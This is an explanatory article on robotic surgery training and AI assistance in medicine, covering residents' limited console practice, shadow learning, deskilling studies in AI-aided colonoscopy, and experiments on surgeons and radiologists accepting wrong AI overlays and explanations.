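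Beane often says that residents get ten to twenty times less practice on the robot. This seems to be a rough estimate for a few hospitals, since in Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable*, Beane describes it as what "generally" happened to residents' operating time at the field sites. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes the figure without limiting it to those hospitals.

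In Kristen's case, the size of the reduction depends heavily on what one compares. Fifteen minutes is a sixteenth of a four-hour operation, so if a resident takes part in nearly all of an open operation and then moves to the robot, her share of the operation falls about sixteen-fold. But Kristen's open operation took at most an hour and three-quarters, so her minutes fell at most about sevenfold. She also spent some of those minutes holding tissue for someone else, which teaches less than dissecting. The reduction is large by any of these measures, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "ten to twenty times".

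### Learning in the shadows

Only a minority of the residents became competent on the robot, and they did it by bending the rules of surgical training. Beane called this shadow learning because it happened out of sight. Nobody discussed it openly, punished it or forbade it.

Some residents committed to robotic surgery very early, often in medical school, by finding research projects or mentors that would give them access to a robot. Beane calls this premature specialisation because they neglected the rest of their training, though most were heading for jobs that needed general surgical skills.

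Others practised away from patients, which Beane calls abstract rehearsal. One resident watched the same one-hour video of an operation perhaps 200 times. Surgeons tend to publish videos of their best work, so viewers rarely see anyone make a mistake and recover from it. Some senior surgeons similarly complained that simulators included too few examples of one problem leading to another. The da Vinci's simulator software often ran only on a real console, so residents had to stay into the evening, when an operating room was free.

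The third route was undersupervised struggle, in which residents operated near the limit of their ability with little expert help. Some worked under "superstar" surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the trickiest part of each. Urology residents from elite programmes rotated into departments where the senior surgeons had less experience with the robot than the residents did. Those surgeons let the residents operate and sometimes asked for their advice. The residents were often tense, but they told Beane that they learned by struggling. This practice should worry patients most, because these supervisors were less able to tell when a resident's work was poor.

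Some residents also took technical questions to experienced scrub technicians, who can see the whole patient, the robot's arms and the anaesthetist throughout an operation. The residents asked, for example, whether the gas pressure in the abdomen was unusual, or when to clear smoke from the view. The senior surgeon often didn't know they were asking. These residents were learning to keep track of what a surgeon can't see from the console, a skill that approved training apparently didn't teach well.

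Shadow learning widened the gap between residents. Senior surgeons gave more console time to those who could already operate, which left less for the others. Yet all were legally and professionally entitled to do robotic surgery when they finished training. One senior surgeon said that graduates from top programmes had only watched, and that watching doesn't teach someone to operate.

Beane explains convincingly why residents get so little practice. The research is less informative about how many surgeons are now unsafe. It relied largely on senior surgeons' judgements of who was good, and the harms it documents were to trainees and the profession. It leaves open whether patients of the less practised graduates did worse.

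### Has training caught up?

Beane did the fieldwork about ten years ago and suggested in a doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, that this kind of rule-breaking probably matters most in the first ten to twenty years after a major technical change. The FDA first cleared a da Vinci for general surgery in 2000, so that period is over, and hospitals have had time to adapt.

Residents at one hospital programme in Cincinnati seem to have acquired the skills they need. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, used records from Intuitive's software, which logs how long each person controls the robot. In 66 surveys completed after operations between January and June 2022, 13 residents guessed their share of the console time before looking it up. The median guess was 26–50% and the median recorded share was 51–75%. Even 51% is about eight times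 Kristen's share.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Senior residents took part in 58 of the 66 operations, and their median guess of the share they had performed fell in the same band as the median recorded share (p = 0.77), so they seem to have had a fair idea of how much they were doing.

The residents' console time is encouraging, but the study covered one small programme, and residents may have been more willing to report operations in which they had done a lot. Of the 66 operations, 28 were groin hernia repairs, which the researchers class as simple. In complex operations, residents' median share was 26–50%, and junior residents typically did no more than a quarter of an operation. Console time also overstates the contribution of anyone who works slowly.

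The study covered only operations with two consoles, because the software can't easily tell apart people who take turns at a single console. A second console lets a trainee see the surgeon's three-dimensional picture and take over some or all of the instruments without anyone changing seats. *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* covers 43,507 American lung operations by 868 surgeons in 2021 and 2022. A second console was active in 42.9% of the operations, but 36.1% of the surgeons never used one. Surgeons with less than five years of experience with the robot were the most likely to use one in nearly every operation.

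Median console time was almost 19 minutes longer with the second console. The extra time may come from letting a trainee operate, but teaching hospitals used second consoles more and may also take on harder cases. An active second console doesn't prove that the trainee did anything. According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane never saw a senior surgeon share control with a resident at the same time.

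There is little evidence that the second console produces better surgeons. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a 2026 review, includes a simulation with 40 medical students in which the one-console and two-console groups tied knots at about the same speed. It also describes 15 trainees who learned entirely on dual consoles over four years. They managed an advanced dissection near the top of the stomach within about five cases, but the study had no comparison group.

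Access also seems patchy outside the United States. In an international survey of urologists, *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons*, the most common answer was that novices could operate in 20–30% of a hospital's robotic cancer cases and 10–20% of the others. Only four respondents, or 5%, said novices had access to all of them. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of gallbladder removal, reports that trainees in structured programmes can take part without raising the complication rate, but that their autonomy still varies widely between programmes.

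One remedy is a proficiency-based curriculum, in which trainees must reach a set standard at each stage before moving on, however many attempts they need. For example, a trainee might have to finish a simulator exercise within a time limit and without dropping anything before operating on a patient. This suits robotic surgery because trainees learn at very different speeds, and completing a fixed number of cases is weak evidence of skill if they spent most of them watching.

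Yoder and colleagues state that the United States has no standard or compulsory robotic curriculum for residents, despite an attempt by a group of surgical societies to create one in 2014. They cite a 2019 survey in which 68% of general surgery programmes had a formal robotic curriculum of some kind. Many programmes adapted theirs from company courses for experienced surgeons. At the Cincinnati hospital, the curriculum consisted of online modules, a session with a da Vinci sales representative, simulator exercises and assisting at the bedside. Ten of the 13 residents had completed it.

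A standard of this kind can certify only the skills it tests. If simulators still contain too few mishaps, a resident could pass every exercise without ever having to stop a bleed covering the camera. Beane therefore argues that trainees need to struggle in real operations, where they can make mistakes and recover from them. That is hard to reconcile with the patient's interest in having the best available surgeon, though open surgery served both aims by keeping the senior surgeon's hands in the wound alongside the trainee's.

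### When the surgeon has to open the patient

Beane also thought that surgeons who specialised early would not be ready to convert to open surgery when something went wrong. Robot breakdowns rarely force a conversion. More often, the surgeon nicks a vein, or cuts into a tumour so that cancer cells leak out. The team then has to undock the robot quickly, and the surgeon has to open the patient and repair the damage by hand.

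Switching from robotic to open surgery partway through an operation is hard. The surgeon first has to put on a sterile gown and gloves, the patient may be losing blood, and the anatomy that looked familiar through the camera is now at the bottom of a deep wound. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people take over from a machine when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but relying on the machine has left them without the practice that would have maintained it.

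Converting robotic operations to open surgery gives surgeons little practice in open technique, because it happens so rarely. In the REAL trial and the Norwegian registries, surgeons converted about 2% of robotic rectal operations. At that rate, a surgeon who did 50 a year would convert one. A resident might see one conversion a year, and in an emergency the senior surgeon would probably do most of it. Surgeons therefore have to learn open surgery from operations that start open, and in some specialties those are becoming rarer.

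*Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* used the national records in which American residents list their operations. Between 2018 and 2024, the total number of hysterectomies per resident stayed about the same, but residents did more by keyhole surgery and fewer through an open abdomen or the vagina. A survey of Irish trainees, cited in *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons*, found that their confidence in doing abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies fell significantly between 2014 and 2021.

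Robots are only part of the reason for the change. The American records can't show what caused it, and the paper also mentions rising numbers of trainees, better drug treatments and referral to subspecialists as possible causes. In Denmark, the rate of hysterectomy fell by about 15% between 2000 and 2015, leaving fewer operations to practise on. *One step forward, two steps back*, an article on preserving surgical skill, notes that educators were worried about graduates' readiness before robots became common. It cites a study in which American trainees operated independently less than 4% of the time. Robotic training then had to fit into the same few years, and Beane found that this sometimes left residents good at neither open nor robotic surgery.

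A surgeon who converts less often also exposes fewer patients to the danger. In REAL, surgeons converted less than half as often with the robot as in keyhole surgery. Total harm is roughly the number of conversions times their average harm, so at those rates each conversion would have to become more than twice as harmful before patients as a group were worse off, though any increase would be worse for the patients who need one.

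To find out whether conversions are becoming more dangerous, researchers would have to compare patients whose surgeons had a lot of open experience with patients whose surgeons had little, and separate emergency conversions from unhurried ones made because an operation had stalled. ROLARR had far too few conversions for this. The loss of open practice is well documented, at least in gynaecology, but its effect on emergency conversions is still an inference.

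### What colonoscopy suggests about experienced doctors

Colonoscopy provides direct evidence on whether experienced doctors lose a skill once a machine helps with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer software analyses the camera's video and marks suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

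Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

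The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. They suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an earlier laboratory study that found doctors' eyes moved around the picture less when such software was on.

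The two periods also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have been rushed or tired. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't rule this out.

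In the second period, doctors who had the software's help found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found unaided earlier. Randomised trials suggest that the software adds about 8 percentage points, which would have raised the rate to about 36%. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the software on, or the software may help less than the trials suggest. But the patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered that period's unaided rate too.

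The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

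Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter in the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this sort of change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may turn their attention to other things, such as looking behind folds in the bowel. This becomes a problem only when the software is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

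Two later studies found no such decline:

| Study | Doctors | When the researchers measured unaided detection | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, Poland | While the doctors used the software on other days | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | One Japanese centre, no novices | While the doctors used the software in other rooms | No decline over three years |
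| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, Norway | After the software was gone | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced, Norway | After the software was gone | 31.9% to 36.3% |

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They counted growths of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not these were adenomas. None of this study's changes in the table was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, a range that excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning during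 the study, which lasted about two years, and their progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore be a temporary lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop expecting help. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

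The Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre with the software in half of its rooms, so the doctors moved between aided and unaided work much as the Polish doctors did. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years, unaided detection didn't decline, and it improved among doctors who were good at it at the start. However, the study covered only one centre, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

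American veterans' hospitals provide a much larger comparison, though of a different kind. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't. They couldn't determine whether doctors had lost any unaided skill, but any loss was too small to cancel the benefit while the software was available.

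The Polish result is therefore an early warning that later research has not confirmed. It is also more relevant to advisory software in surgery than to the da Vinci, which leaves the surgeon to do all the looking. A surgeon who worked for years with an overlay that coloured the ureter might search for it less carefully when the overlay was off. The colonoscopy studies are a good reason to check whether this happens, but they are not enough to assume that it does.

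### Who decides that a surgeon is competent?

The United States has no separate licence for operating a surgical robot. Surgeons finish a training programme, usually take a specialty board's examinations, and then apply to a hospital for privileges, or permission to do particular operations there. Each hospital sets its own requirements for robotic privileges, typically a course and some cases under an experienced colleague.

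This leaves much of the decision to institutions with an interest in the answer. In the article on SurgRob, Beane describes a robotic "arms race" in which middle-ranking hospitals advertise their machines. A hospital that has paid for a robot wants surgeons to use it. Its standards aren't necessarily low, but the colleagues who judge a new surgeon may not be experts themselves, as the urology residents found when their supervisors asked them for advice.

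Case logs are the main national record of what American residents have done, and the accrediting body uses summaries of them to compare and approve programmes, but they are a poor measure of competence. *Surgical Case Logging*, a 2026 review focused mainly on orthopaedics, describes them as prone to error and open to fraud, and says they often fail to show how difficult a case was or how much of it the resident did. In a survey of 18 orthopaedic programmes, only 53% of residents had been formally trained to fill them in. In robotic surgery, two residents with 50 cases each could have spent very different amounts of time controlling the instruments.

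Automatic console records would be more informative, but they show only who was operating, not how well. To assess skill, assessors commonly use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills, which scores a surgeon from 1 to 5 on criteria such as depth perception, use of both hands, control of the robot and sensitivity to force. Yoder and colleagues suggest a national examination like the existing one for keyhole surgery. It could break a hernia repair into basic manoeuvres, such as freeing the lining of the abdomen, placing a mesh and stitching it in.

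A surgeon could do well on all of these and still fail to notice that the patient was deteriorating, so non-technical skills, which include situation awareness, decision-making, communication and leadership, need their own assessment. The standard scale, Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons, was designed in the 2000s for surgeons at the table. In 2017 Nicholas Raison and colleagues published a version for robotic surgery, the Interpersonal and Cognitive Assessment for Robotic Surgery. The Oxford tool that Clanahan and Awad describe is used to rate robotic teams.

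Such ratings are useful for feedback, since an assessor can tell a surgeon that nobody answered the last three requests. They are harder to use for deciding who passes, because a surgeon's score depends partly on how skilled the assistant is. A fairer test might give every candidate the same simulated emergency with the same scripted team. For example, the script could have the anaesthetist mention a falling blood pressure once, quietly.

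In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the software switched off. Surgeons who operate with robots could similarly maintain their open surgery skills by rehearsing an emergency conversion with their usual team, from the first sign of bleeding through undocking the robot to controlling the vessel by hand. Hospitals could make this rehearsal a condition of renewing surgeons' privileges.

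## Do surgeons catch wrong advice from software?

The colonoscopy studies tested doctors with the software switched off, but software can also be wrong while it is on. The patient then depends on the surgeon to notice, and most plans for AI in the operating room assume that the surgeon will. *AI in the OR*, Congdon's news article on the ethics of these tools, lists among its main points that surgeons must remain the final decision-makers. But *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns that surgeons may accept a wrong recommendation without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call this automation bias, a term that also covers missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

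### How the colours get onto the screen

Much of the research concerns gallbladder removal, a very common operation with one notorious mistake. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and leave the common bile duct, which carries bile to the bowel. The two can look alike, and if the surgeon cuts the common bile duct by mistake, the patient may need major reconstructive surgery. Surgeons therefore aim for the "critical view of safety" before they cut the cystic duct or the cystic artery. They clear the fat and fibrous tissue around both, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that only two structures run into the gallbladder.

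To build this kind of software, a team has surgeons outline areas in still frames from recorded operations, such as where it is safe or dangerous to dissect. The team then trains a neural network to reproduce the outlines. For each pixel, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and training adjusts the network's weights until the scores match the surgeons' outlines as closely as possible. During an operation, the software runs each new frame through the network and colours the pixels that score above a threshold, such as 0.5.

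One such system, GoNoGoNet, colours safe zones green and dangerous zones red. Another, DeepCVS, checks whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view. A hospital can run several networks at once. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality* describes experimental operating rooms in Strasbourg where a single computer tracked the instruments, outlined the anatomy, identified the stage of the operation and assessed the critical view, all in real time.

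A pixel that scores 0.51 turns the same green as one that scores 0.99, so the surgeon can't tell a near-guess from a firm result. The surgeon also sees no reasons for the colouring, because the network learned only to match experts' drawings. Those drawings show where the experts thought it would be safe to cut, based on a picture, and nobody tested their opinions by cutting there.

Developers usually score an overlay by dividing the area that both it and the experts' drawing cover by the area that either covers. Systems for gallbladder surgery typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the experts and the software each mark 1,000 pixels as safe, and 750 of these coincide. Together they cover 1,250 pixels, so the score is 0.6, and a quarter of the area the software marks as safe lies outside the experts' zone. Much of that quarter may be at blurred edges where two surgeons would also disagree.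 The best systems do far better at finding the ducts (a mean average precision of up to 98%), but a system can score well on that measure without tracing the edges exactly.

Averages like these can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality* compared the standard measures with surgeons' ratings of overlays. Overlap was among the measures that agreed best with the surgeons, but the measures often missed when overlays were unstable or marked things that weren't there, both of which the surgeons complained about. Novices tended to rate the overlays more leniently, so the people who would rely on them most may also be the least critical of them.

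### Sixty per cent of the wrong overlays

Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues tested whether surgeons would reject bad advice in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an article in a surgical newsletter, gives the main results. Nineteen surgeons judged overlays that suggested where to cut, on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays were mock-ups, and some were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time.

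Those percentages are consistent with the surgeons having judged 160 correct overlays and accepted 123. The surgeons had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. They accepted correct overlays 16 percentage points more often than incorrect ones (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 29), and the true uncertainty is larger because each surgeon made several of the decisions. Accepting every overlay would have been right in 160 of 231 cases (69.3%), which is slightly better than the surgeons did.

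It would be unfair to conclude that the surgeons' judgement was worthless, because the two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that 10 of every 100 suggestions from some future product are wrong, and that surgeons accept right and wrong ones at the rates in the experiment:

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right suggestions | 69 | 21 |
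| 10 wrong suggestions | 6 | 4 |

The surgeon accepts about 75 suggestions, of which 6 are wrong. Review has reduced the share of errors from 10% to about 8%, and has discarded 21 good suggestions to do it. Better software doesn't change the proportions much. In general,

odds of error after review = odds of error before review × (0.606 ÷ 0.769)

so review removes about a fifth of the odds of error whatever they were to begin with. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, about 0.8% of the accepted ones would be.

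In the example, the surgeon's review prevents four wrong cuts but causes 21 needless rejections. Review is worth having if a wrong cut is more than about five times as bad as a needless rejection. That will usually be true, since a surgeon who rejects a good suggestion may cut somewhere else that is also safe. Review is still a much weaker safeguard than the phrase "final decision-maker" implies.

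These rates may not apply to real operations. Surgeons looking at a still frame can't move the camera, pull on the tissue or ask a colleague, as they would in an operation when unsure. In an operation they also cut gradually, and may notice that the tissue isn't behaving as the overlay led them to expect. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment had a bleeding patient or had been operating for four hours. Almost a third of the experiment's overlays were also wrong, which is unrealistic and should make people suspicious, whereas a surgeon who has seen 500 good overlays in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

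### Deference or an honest mistake?

A surgeon might accept a wrong overlay out of trust in the software, which is automation bias, or because the surgeon would have cut in the same wrong place without it. The harm to the patient is the same in both cases, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how often automation bias was the cause.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

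| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures compare how radiologists did with good and bad advice, and some of them would have made mistakes without any advice.

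In a stricter test, people answer alone first, and researchers then count how often bad advice makes them abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes such a test with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI support. The support improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. In a similar experiment, endoscopists changed 9% of their initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones and disregarded correct guidance in 16% of cases.

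Doctors seem to abandon a right answer fairly rarely, even though they miss a large share of wrong advice. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the specialties, tasks and ways of counting differ, but they suggest that some of the 60.6% in the surgical experiment was the surgeons' own error. This isn't very reassuring, because a surgeon is useful as a check only where the surgeon and the software make different mistakes, and both are likely to struggle with the same scarred, inflamed gallbladder.

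More encouragingly, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists followed AI advice about growths in the bowel more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* cites their experiment as a demonstration of people and AI working together. The surgeons judging incisions showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be of much use.

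In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, and it pulled people's estimates closer to the software's. People with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did people with more belief in their own ability, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The endoscopists' confidence also rose with AI support and fell when the researchers withdrew it, although their accuracy did not fall. A surgeon who feels sure while using an on-screen overlay should probably not treat that feeling as an independent check on the software.

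Even a correct overlay may hinder experienced surgeons. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* reports a randomised study in which surgeons watched videos of real injuries, with or without anatomical overlays from a system called EUREKA, and recorded when they thought an injury had occurred. On one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlays, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 higher. Surgeons without Japan's certificate of skill in keyhole surgery did better with the overlays. Certified surgeons did worse (70.4% with overlays against 84.6% without), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers speculate that overlays may sometimes distract experts or interfere with how they search an image. The overlays didn't lead surgeons to report more injuries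 that hadn't happened.

### Do explanations help?

An obvious remedy is to show the surgeon why the software reached its answer. Image software usually does this with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the result. Grad-CAM, a common method, works backwards through the network to estimate how much the features detected in each region raised the score for the chosen answer.

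A heatmap shows the surgeon which part of the image influenced the network's answer, but not whether that part supports the answer. Suppose software mislabels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The heatmap will probably highlight the duct, just as it would if the label were correct. The surgeon sees that the software used a sensible part of the image and may trust it more.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a test of this problem. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. The article concludes that AI can mislead radiologists and make the error more persuasive. However, six readers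 is a small sample, and radiologists have longer to study a heatmap than a surgeon does in the middle of a dissection.

Explanations in words ought to be easier to check. Language models that can process images now produce such explanations for surgical video, and *SurgOnAir* (2026) presents a system that narrates an operation in real time. A good system of this kind might report that a third structure still runs into the gallbladder, and the surgeon could check by looking for it.

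STITCHES summarises an October 2026 study from the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* in which targeted prompts made AI narration of gallbladder surgery sound more like a surgeon's but didn't make its safety checks reliable. This is a problem because a surgeon may reasonably take professional language as a sign of competence. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language could make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly.

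In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed the reasons a model gave for calling parts of a gallbladder operation safe or unsafe. Some reasons only described a position, such as "the lower to centre-right part of the image" for the unsafe region, and so were no use as evidence about anatomy. Others referred to tissue that wasn't in the image. A surgeon could catch this second fault quite easily, but only by taking the time to compare the explanation with the image.

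Heart surgeons had trouble judging plausible text even when they were not operating. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases. The answers scored 0.920 out of 1 for understanding the case but only 0.507 for patient safety. The surgeons then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of them from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, so their initial mistakes were mostly too generous. The scores are dated because the models tested included OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long overtaken, but surgeons may still rate such answers too generously.

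Breaking the judgement into parts looks more promising. In *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), models assessed the critical view of safety through a list of separate checks, giving a yes-or-no answer and a justification for each. This made the assessments more accurate and easier to audit, since a surgeon who disagrees can find the check that went wrong. The models were reliable on simple observations, such as whether an instrument was blocking the view, but varied a great deal on the anatomy that determines whether it is safe to cut. Surgeons would therefore get less dependable help with the harder questions. The experiment tested only the models, so it doesn't show whether surgeons who see the list reject more bad advice.

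### Would it help to show how sure the software is?

The network already computes a score for each pixel, so the software could show it, perhaps by making doubtful areas paler. This would help only if the scores were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of areas with a score of 0.8 are labelled correctly.

In the earlier example, 10 of the software's 100 suggestions were wrong. Suppose the software marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful. If those 20 include eight of the errors, the surgeon knows where to look, and the other 80 suggestions contain only two errors. If the confidence scores are unrelated to the errors, the 20 doubtful suggestions will include only about two errors, and the other eight or so will reach the surgeon without being marked as doubtful. Neural networks are often overconfident about images unlike those they were trained on, so the second outcome could occur in a patient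 with unusual anatomy.

How software displays a score also matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues, but does not show experimentally, that a probability given to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. Outside medicine, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested confidence scores in 2020 by asking people to predict strangers' incomes with AI help. The scores led people to trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers thought that, to improve accuracy, people also needed to know something the AI didn't. Surgeons often do, because they can probe the tissue and remember the patient's scan. A confidence display might therefore help them more than it helped the study's participants.

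### The case for guidance

The best argument for overlays is that surgeons can misidentify anatomy without noticing. Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries in 2003 and attributed 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion. The surgeons had the skill to do the operation, but they mistook one duct for another and cut it. In Klein's model, they recognised a familiar pattern that wasn't there. Nothing seemed wrong, so they had no reason to ask for help.

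Software that marked the common bile duct at that moment could correct the illusion, because expectations formed earlier in the operation would not affect its output, but the surgeon would have to believe it. The surgeons in the incision experiment rejected 23% of the correct overlays, and a surgeon experiencing an illusion might reject more. The benefit of guidance therefore depends on what happens when the surgeon and the software disagree, and on which of them is right more often.

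Researchers at Oita University in Japan studied these disagreements. Beginners and experts marked anatomical landmarks on video clips, then saw the AI's markings and could revise their own. They changed 27% of their markings, and assessors considered 70% of the changes safer. This is a good result, and better than the incision experiment would suggest. However, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* notes that the clips lasted 20 seconds, came from a single hospital and showed only mildly inflamed gallbladders. The ducts are hardest to tell apart when inflammation is severe.

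Guidance can also help after the operation, when nobody has to act on it within seconds. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, AI-supported coaching improved practising surgeons' performance in a randomised study and helped them achieve the critical view more often. The review favours uses like this in the near term because an imperfect prediction doesn't lead directly to an irreversible cut. A surgeon who learns to get a better view this way would also operate more safely without the software.

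Surgeons are keen on AI guidance but have hardly used it. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents. Although 79.2% had never used AI tools during an operation, 86.8% agreed that the tools could improve surgical performance, and 75.5% were confident about relying on clinically validated ones. Yet 83.0% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or lower. This combination is a little worrying because most of this confidence can't come from experience of the tools' mistakes, though surgeons who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most.

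The surgeons rated anatomy recognition most useful (4.57), followed by risk detection (4.45). Decision guidance scored only 3.51. They seem to want software that identifies what they are looking at and leaves the decisions to them. This is sensible, because a surgeon can check the name of a structure against its position and where it leads. In practice, though, identification and decision are less separate, because once a surgeon accepts that the green tube is the cystic duct, the decision to clip and cut it follows almost automatically.

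Finding out whether overlays prevent injuries is much harder than finding out whether surgeons like them. A registered trial, listed on Syfrah, compares standard gallbladder surgery with surgery guided by GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS. A research coordinator runs both models on a monitor in the operating room, and the surgeon can ask to switch between them or turn them off. The researchers collect surgeons' and observers' reports and review patients' charts for up to 30 days.

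A trial that measured injuries directly would need roughly 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if guidance halved the injury rate. This assumes that surgeons injure the bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000 operations without guidance, a common estimate. Smaller trials have to use substitute measures, such as how often surgeons achieve the critical view. These can show that guidance changes what surgeons do, but they are poor at detecting the rare case in which guidance leads a surgeon to make a wrong cut they would otherwise have avoided.

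## What is left for the surgeon when the robot carries out part of the operation?

A surgeon who distrusts a coloured overlay can ignore it and cut somewhere else. If the robot is making the cut, the surgeon has to notice any mistake and stop the machine before it does damage. Hospitals already use robots that cut bone or limit the surgeon's cutting of it, and researchers are now training other robots to carry out parts of soft-tissue operations.

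### A boundary around the saw

To enforce the boundary of a planned cut, Stryker's Mako has to know where the blade is relative to the bone. In a knee replacement, the team pins trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone, and a camera in the room follows these and another tracker on the robot's arm. While the blade is inside the planned region, the motors carry the arm's weight and the saw moves freely. If the blade crosses the edge, the motors push back:

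resisting force = stiffness of the boundary × distance past the edge

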